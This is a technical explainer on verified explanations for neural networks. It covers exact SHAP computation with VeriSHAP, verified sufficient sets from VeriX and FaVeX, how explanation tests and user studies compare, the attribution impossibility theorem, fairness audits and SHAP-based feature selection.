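To bound feature i's SHAP value, the method finds a lower and an upper limit on its marginal contribution in each branch B, multiplies both by the branch's total Shapley weight and adds up the results:

$$\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\underline{\Delta}_B\ \le\ \phi_i\ \le\ \sum_B\Lambda_B\,\overline{\Delta}_B,\qquad \Lambda_B=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

Here s is the number of other features fixed on or off in the branch, and r is how many of those are on. If the limits are too far apart, VeriSHAP splits a branch in two, with one more feature fixed on in one half and off in the other.

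In the model 2x₁ + 4 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, feature 1 adds 2 when feature 2 is absent and 6 when it is present, regardless of feature 3. A single branch covering all four coalitions of the other features therefore bounds the SHAP value of feature 1 between 2 and 6. Splitting on feature 2 gives two branches, each with a weight of 1/2. Feature 1 contributes exactly 2 in one branch and exactly 6 in the other, so its SHAP value is 4. If the model had 30 more features that simply added to the score, as x₃ does, the number of coalitions would rise from four to over four billion, but two branches would still be enough.

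The full program avoids repeating work by bounding the coalition values for all the features at once. It stops splitting a branch when the branch's lower and upper bounds meet, but in the worst case it has to split until every branch holds a single coalition.

### What VeriSHAP can compute

Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten 2 into an 8-by-8 grid and treated the 64 patches as features. This gives more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, yet VeriSHAP found the exact SHAP values for the network's "4" score in 34 seconds. Its bounds on these values already showed the general pattern after 25 seconds. VeriSHAP succeeded because the bounds showed that the value was constant across large groups of coalitions, so it didn't need to split those groups further.

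This was a favourable case. The baseline was zero, normally black in these images, so replacing an already black patch would have changed nothing. Many of the 64 features may therefore have been null players. Using a single baseline also avoids averaging over background rows.

The tests on tabular data used 100 background rows. The table shows median times on a GPU with 48 GB of memory, with a limit of 600 seconds. "Within 10%" means the interval's midpoint is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

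| Dataset | Features | Plain enumeration | VeriSHAP within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Automobile | 25 | No result | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | No result | 49 s | 322 s | No result |
| Sonar | 60 | No result | 13 s | No result | No result |

Enumerating every coalition was faster than VeriSHAP for up to 2²⁰ coalitions, but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions and the looser bounds for 2⁶⁰. But if 60 features shared an output equally, each would receive less than 2% of it, so an interval that extends 10% of the output in either direction may not show whether a feature's contribution is positive, let alone where it ranks.

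The number of features also does not reliably predict whether the method will work. VeriSHAP found no tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features, on hepatitis C, lung cancer and the popularity of online news. Running time also depends on the type of unit in the network. On a mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU units but 670 seconds with tanh units, whose smooth curves never become exactly linear.

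Exact values can also be used to check the estimators. On the three datasets that Boetius and colleagues present, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely. Running an estimator once is much faster than running VeriSHAP but gives no indication of the error. To measure the spread of the estimates, Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times, which took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, far longer than the exact calculation.

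### Finding sufficient sets in neural networks

Researchers have mostly computed sufficient sets for images, where the deletion algorithm needs one query per pixel. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), an early system for this, sped up the search for a small set by testing pixels in increasing order of their effect on the model's confidence.

On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 5% in each pixel, VeriX took 175 seconds per image and returned sets of 181 pixels on average. When it checked the pixels in random order, the sets averaged 294 pixels. On traffic signs, with changes of only 0.5%, it took 854 seconds and returned 357 pixels. The digit network was very small by current standards, with two hidden layers of ten ReLU units each.

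Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduced the time by running most queries on a smaller copy of the network. They merge units that behave alike and have the small network return a range of outputs wide enough to contain the original's output. Any set that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the small network produces a counterexample, the method tries it on the original. If it is a counterexample there too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the small network is too crude, so the method splits some of the merged units and tries again.

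A simplified example in the paper has three inputs and two classes. With only the third input fixed, the small network gives class 2 a score between 17 and 59 and class 1 a score between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that class 2 always scores higher. Splitting one unit off narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 for class 2 and 8 to 22 for class 1. They no longer overlap, which proves that the third input is sufficient by itself.

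This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on digits and from about six and a half hours to under three on traffic signs. Both procedures end with the same set if they have enough time, but the faster one removes more pixels before a deadline. After 100 seconds on digits, it had reduced the set to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard procedure.

Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors, a popular method that uses sampling to look for nearly sufficient sets. It took about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its sets were sufficient. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 3% were sufficient.

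*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* introduces FaVeX, a method that reuses work from one query to the next. It keeps the cases into which the verifier split the previous problem, and starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest in the last search. It also tests features in batches until this stops helping. The table gives its results on handwritten digits, where the largest change ε is a fraction of the full brightness range.

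| Network | ReLU units | ε | Pixels in the set | Time per image | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small layers | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s | 100 |
| Two wider layers | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s | 100 |
| Three-layer convolutional | About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min | 10 |
| Seven-layer convolutional | About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min | 3 |

On the smallest network, testing pixels one at a time with the same verifier took 183 seconds, nearly nine times as long as FaVeX. The two larger networks were trained to be robust and easier to verify, so FaVeX would probably take longer on an ordinary network of the same size. Three images are also too few for a reliable average.

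### When the verifier cannot decide

If the verifier runs out of time while checking a feature, the deletion algorithm keeps that feature fixed, so the sufficient set it returns may be larger than necessary.

For the small network with two ReLU units, the interval method returns an explanation that is larger than necessary. When x₂ is fixed at 1 and x₁ varies, the method gives a lower bound of 0.5 for the margin, so x₁ can be left out of the explanation. When x₂ varies as well, the bound drops to −1.5, which is inconclusive, so the method keeps x₂ and returns {x₂}. But splitting the problem showed that no permitted change alters the prediction, so the minimal sufficient set is empty and neither input is relevant. If the algorithm had tried to free x₂ first, it would have returned {x₁} instead.

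Wu and colleagues measured this loss by replacing their verifier with one that computes bounds without splitting cases. On digits, the average set grew from 181 to 331 pixels, although the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs, the average set grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, because the permitted changes were much smaller, so rough bounds were usually good enough.

On the largest network in the FaVeX experiments, the ordinary procedure spent about four hours on each digit and returned sets of 452 pixels. It found no counterexamples, so it gave no evidence that any of those pixels had to be in the set. FaVeX therefore labels each pixel in the set as either decisive or undecided. When a query runs out of time, it marks the pixel as undecided and lets it vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With this change, the sets for the same images had 207 decisive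 pixels and 249 undecided ones.

However, a counterexample for a decisive pixel may also change undecided pixels. It shows that the pixel can help to alter the prediction, but the set might still be sufficient without that pixel if the undecided pixels stay fixed. Fixing all the decisive and undecided pixels guarantees the prediction, and this combined set was only about 1% larger than before.

### What each guarantee covers

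An exact SHAP value is exact only for the chosen value function, and a set of inputs proved sufficient is guaranteed to be so only within the chosen perturbation region. In an image of a 2, for example, a black background pixel can belong to VeriX's sufficient set even though its SHAP value is zero under a black baseline.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the region. For one image of a 0, Wu and colleagues found that no change of up to 1% per pixel could alter the prediction, but this result does not cover a change of 5%.

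If they run out of time, VeriSHAP returns a wider interval and the deletion algorithm returns a larger set, but both results are still correct. KernelSHAP returns a single estimate that may be wrong by an unknown amount. A theorem bounds LeverageSHAP's error, but only for the fit as a whole and with a small probability of failure, so two features with similar attributions may still be in the wrong order.

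Corrected SHAP scores can require answers to up to 2ⁿ sufficiency queries, each of which is already hard for a large network. Undecided queries are also a bigger problem here than in the deletion algorithm. If a verifier cannot decide a coalition that is sufficient, counting that coalition as 0 lowers the scores of the features inside it and raises the scores of those outside it. An exact ranking would therefore need answers that verifiers for large networks often cannot give for even one coalition.

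## What people can do with each kind of answer

Nobody has a correct list of which features mattered to a prediction, so researchers compare explanation methods by scoring them on tests. Every test relies on some definition of importance, and a method that uses a similar definition has an advantage.

### Tests that share a method's definition

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use a version of the deletion test that tracks how unsure the model becomes as they remove the top-ranked features one by one. They measure this with entropy, H, which is highest when the model is least certain of the class. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input without its top k features and d is the number of features, the score is:

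$$1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x^{(0)})}$$

A low score is good because it means removing the first few features was enough to make the model uncertain. A smallest-change test, such as Hsieh and colleagues' Robustness-Sᵣ, instead measures the smallest change to the top-ranked features that alters the prediction.

The linear classifier from earlier sections shows that the choice of test can determine which measure does better. Its score is 4a + b + 2c − 0.5, which is 4.5 at the input (0, 3, 1), and each feature averages 0. For simplicity, the deletion columns show the score instead of the entropy after the top features are set to their averages. Lower numbers are better in every column.

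| Ranking | Score without top feature | Score without top two | Smallest change to top feature | Smallest change to each of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By SHAP value: b, c, a | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| By smallest change: a, c, b | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 |

Each ranking does best on the test that repeats its own calculation, so that result is not independent evidence that the ranking is right. In a linear model, the deletion test replaces a feature with its average, which lowers the score by exactly the feature's SHAP value. The smallest-change test repeats the calculation behind the robustness-based ranking.

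Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful to the model. One likely reason is that the tests define importance differently.

### Whether test scores predict usefulness

Such tests could still be worth running if their scores predicted how well an explanation helps its users. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether they did for eight versions of SHAP. Their 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well. Together they completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud.

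Participants saw each case's details and the model's risk score. They also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, along with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". A control condition left out this explanation. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Every version of the explanation had the same layout, and participants did not know which one they were seeing.

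The table gives results for five of the eight versions. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome became more likely. The baseline for accuracy and confidence is no explanation, and the baseline for clarity is the average explanation.

| How SHAP fills in absent features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
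| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, each value drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Only from cases with chosen outputs | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The version with the best deletion score had the worst clarity rating. The version that draws only on cases with chosen outputs scored best on the reverse test, which adds features back in order of importance, but participants also found it confusing. In a case-by-case analysis, none of the standard test scores correlated with higher clarity or confidence. Confidence was lower for explanations that gave most of the credit to a few features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

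No version reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, however. The odds ratio of 1.19 has a standard error of 0.23, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 1.7, and a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

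*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that it is hard to see how scores that ignore relevance could avoid misleading human decision-makers. In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, no version of SHAP reliably made decisions worse. But they did not separately analyze the cases in which SHAP gave credit to irrelevant features, so the 2023 paper could still be right about those cases.

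Much less evidence exists about how people use sufficient sets. Controlled studies that give people verified sets appear to be very rare, and the user study by Hsieh and colleagues concerned rankings without a verified guarantee. Researchers in this field mostly judge explanations by logical correctness, size and running time. The audit compared versions of SHAP only with one another and with no explanation, so it is not evidence that analysts would do better with sufficient sets.

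### Explaining a score to the person affected

A refused applicant can use SHAP to learn why their score is worse than other people's, and a contrastive set to learn what would have changed the decision. The altered input that a verifier finds for the contrastive set also gives specific values that would be enough to change the decision.

These answers also differ in how hard they are to compute. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call contrastive sets "necessary reasons". For a class of problems that includes decision trees, they give an algorithm that lists all the shortest contrastive sets and whose running time grows moderately with the length of the list. Finding even one shortest sufficient set is hard for the same class. It is therefore easier for a lender with a decision tree to tell applicants the fewest features they would need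 to change than the fewest facts that guarantee the refusal.

An applicant cannot rely on a chart of SHAP values alone for advice on how to improve their score. Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant who earns $30,000 an approval score of 50. Between $28,000 and $32,000, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Everyone in the background data has an income outside that range, and their scores average 40 in both models. The SHAP value of income is then +10 in both, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a small raise would help.

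### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem applies generally to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete methods satisfy the efficiency axiom. Linear means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Their examples include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

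Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated. In the earlier duplicate-feature example, it gave half the credit to a feature the model did not use. The theorem therefore applies to the baseline and marginal versions but not to the conditional version, though this doesn't make the conditional version any better at the same tasks.

The theorem also needs two assumptions:

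- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the background data include some values outside the range of interest. One such training example is enough.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart within the range, such as a rising output and a falling one, and may use only the attributions. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the falling kind, and specificity is the chance of recognising the rising kind, each for the least favourable model of that kind. For any rule the user might adopt:

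$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip is right half the time for both rising and falling models. A rule that recognises falling models at least 90% of the time is only guaranteed to recognise rising models 10% of the time, and a user could do as well by randomly guessing "falling" in 90% of cases. As in the income example, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the outputs further away until the attribution takes any desired value.

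This theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, which is a different claim.

The theorem is about the worst case, so a user who knows that a model is simple can do better. If the model is linear, the user can work out its behaviour from the SHAP values and the baseline. But Bilodeau and colleagues also find average-case errors in a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with suitable background data, the sign of the attribution is wrong 25% to 50% of the time as a guide to whether the output rises or falls.

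They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 test examples per network. To establish the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. The two tasks were to say whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher average output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

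SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

These tests define the right answer by small changes to one feature, which favours gradients just as deletion tests can favour SHAP. But the tests are fair for people who use SHAP to answer this kind of question, as some do. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

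Sufficient sets fall outside the theorem because a list of features does not sum to a prediction. Covert and colleagues observe that feature-selection methods do not seem to have counterparts of efficiency or additivity. Falling outside the theorem doesn't mean that sufficient sets can answer every question that SHAP cannot.

In the two income models, suppose that the perturbation region is incomes from $28,000 to $32,000 and that any change in the score counts. Both models then have {income} as their only minimal sufficient set. This shows that the score depends on income within that range, since a model with a constant score there would have an empty minimal sufficient set. It does not show whether a raise would help. To learn that, the applicant needs an altered input and its score.

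The perturbation region also has to match the question. If the region were the whole input space, a model whose output was constant near $30,000 but changed at $100,000 would again give {income}. With several features, the investigator must check whether income forms a contrastive set by itself.

### Finding features a model should not rely on

An auditor may want to know whether a lender's model uses an applicant's ethnicity. If changing the recorded ethnicity alone can turn a refusal into an approval, {ethnicity} is a contrastive set, and by the duality every minimal sufficient set contains ethnicity. Darwiche and Ji list detecting biased decisions as one use of a "complete reason", a logical formula from which one can derive all the minimal sufficient sets for a decision. They show how to construct this formula efficiently for decision trees.

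This check does not detect a proxy such as postcode. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for indirect effects by training a second classifier to predict a person's group from the SHAP values of the model's decision. If the classifier does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. This can happen even when approval rates are equal, because a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another.

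SHAP's signed contributions are useful here because they can reveal effects that cancel out in the final decision. But the method can also flag differences that a lender might defend. If one group has lower incomes on average, its SHAP values for income will usually be lower in any model that rewards income, and the second classifier can use those values to guess the group. The auditor still has to decide whether using income is justified.

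*Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) was an early attempt to find suspect features in images by examining the proofs that verifiers produce. Its method, ProFIt, starts with the units in the layer just before a network's output. For each unit, the verifier computes a range that contains every value the unit can take within the perturbation region. ProFIt looks for a small group of units that, with the other units' connections to the output cut, is still enough to prove that the prediction cannot change.

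Suppose the margin in favour of the predicted class is 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.1h₃, and the verifier finds that h₁ lies between 1 and 3, h₂ between 0.5 and 2, and h₃ between 0 and 4. The margin is then at least 2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.1. Without h₂ and h₃ it is still at least 2, so h₁ alone is enough to prove that the margin is positive. ProFIt ranks the units by the largest amount each could contribute, here 6, 2 and 0.4, and tries to discard the lower half of the ranking at each step. It then uses gradients to show which pixels affect the remaining units.

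On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, proofs for ordinary networks depended on parts of the image unrelated to the object. Proofs for networks trained on adversarial examples depended less on such parts. Training with a verifier removed this dependence, but the proofs then also missed some meaningful parts of the image. Networks trained with both techniques gave results between those of the two techniques alone.

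These results suggest that a prediction can be provably robust for poor reasons. They are weaker evidence about which pixels the prediction itself depends on, because the ranges vary with the verifier and two networks that give identical outputs can have different proofs. Cutting a unit's connections also differs from holding an input at its actual value, so ProFIt's groups are not sufficient sets of input features.

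### Deciding which features to drop

Practitioners often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases and drop the features with the lowest averages. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) question this use. They use small invented examples to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against choosing good features. They then explore the problem in simulations with SHAP and SAGE, a related method that divides a model's overall performance among its features.

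When features are duplicated, dividing credit fairly can conflict with choosing the most useful feature. Suppose either of two identical features improves a model's accuracy by 10 points, having both adds nothing more, and an unrelated third feature adds 6 points. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 6. Someone who used these values to choose a single feature would keep the third and end up with 4 points less accuracy than one of the copies would give. The equal split is fair to the two copies, but each copy's value understates how useful it would be without the other.

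*Feature Importance* (2023) calls this kind of problem correlation distortion and finds it in LOCO too. LOCO (leave one covariate out) measures how much worse the predictions become without a feature. It gives each copy a score of 0 because the other copy can replace it, but dropping both would lose all 10 points. Dropping one feature at a time and recalculating the scores after each drop avoids this mistake.

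A feature may be unsafe to drop even if SHAP scores it at zero in every case. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example in which the real inputs form a ring. Marginal SHAP scores a feature at zero at every point on the ring, even though the output depends on it.

A model with four equally likely inputs has the same problem. Its output is x₁(1 − 4x₂²).

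| Real input (x₁, x₂) | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On real inputs, the output always equals x₁, yet SHAP gives x₁ no credit. Marginal SHAP also evaluates the model at combinations that never occur, such as (1, 1), where the output is −3. As a result, at the input (1, 0), x₁ contributes −1 if it joins first and +1 if it joins second, which averages to zero. Anyone who dropped x₁ and kept x₂ could no longer tell (1, 0) from (−1, 0).

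As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately, then using the shuffled rows both as the background data and as the cases to explain. In the four-input example, the cases now include (1, 1), where x₁ has a SHAP value of −2, and each feature's SHAP values average 1/2 in absolute value over all the shuffled combinations. They prove that a feature has a SHAP value of zero at every such combination if and only if the model's output does not depend on that feature at any of them.

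They also prove a bound for models with d features and outputs between 0 and 1. If a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error below d²ε. They prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. This second bound holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates are far from the true SHAP values.

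This limit can be too loose to help. With 20 features and an average of 0.001, it is 0.4, but a function that always returns 1/2 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The guarantee improves on that only if the average is below 0.000625. The error is also averaged over shuffled data, in which realistic inputs may be rare. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to make the common practice of using SHAP to drop features sounder, but they do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for this.

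A feature is safe to drop from a classifier if it is irrelevant to every prediction over the whole input space, because the classifier then never uses it. If the feature can ever change the predicted class by itself, it is relevant to that prediction. This rule is exact, but it keeps both copies of a duplicated feature if the model uses both, and it keeps a feature that affects only one unusual input. Someone who wants a smaller model with nearly the same accuracy needs to measure accuracy after retraining, because neither SHAP values nor sufficient sets show it.

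### Certifying behaviour under small input changes

To prove that small changes cannot alter a prediction, an engineer needs a verifier or another method that covers all those changes. Even exact SHAP values cannot prove this. Vidal and Ferry identify formal certificates as a main advantage of exact optimisation over heuristic methods, and scalability as its main difficulty.

For a few features, repeated queries offer a weaker alternative. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. A departure of size ε then cannot appear and vanish again within a distance shorter than 2ε/L. If a feature can move by up to δ, each random query therefore has a chance of at least 2ε/(Lδ) of finding the departure, and n queries find it with a probability of at least:

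$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% departure in the output, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries find the departure at least 92% of the time. For ten features that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. If the chance per query keeps shrinking at the same rate, 20 features would need about 200 million. The calculation requires knowing L, which can be hard to bound tightly for a neural network.

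If the verifier shows that the prediction can change, the engineer can still use SHAP to search for a sufficient set of inputs to protect. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* describes how researchers use an informal explanation as the starting point for a formal one. An engineer could fix the inputs with the largest SHAP values, add more until the verifier confirms that the set is sufficient, and then use the deletion algorithm to remove unnecessary ones. The SHAP ranking affects which minimal set the engineer finds, but the guarantee comes only from the verifier.
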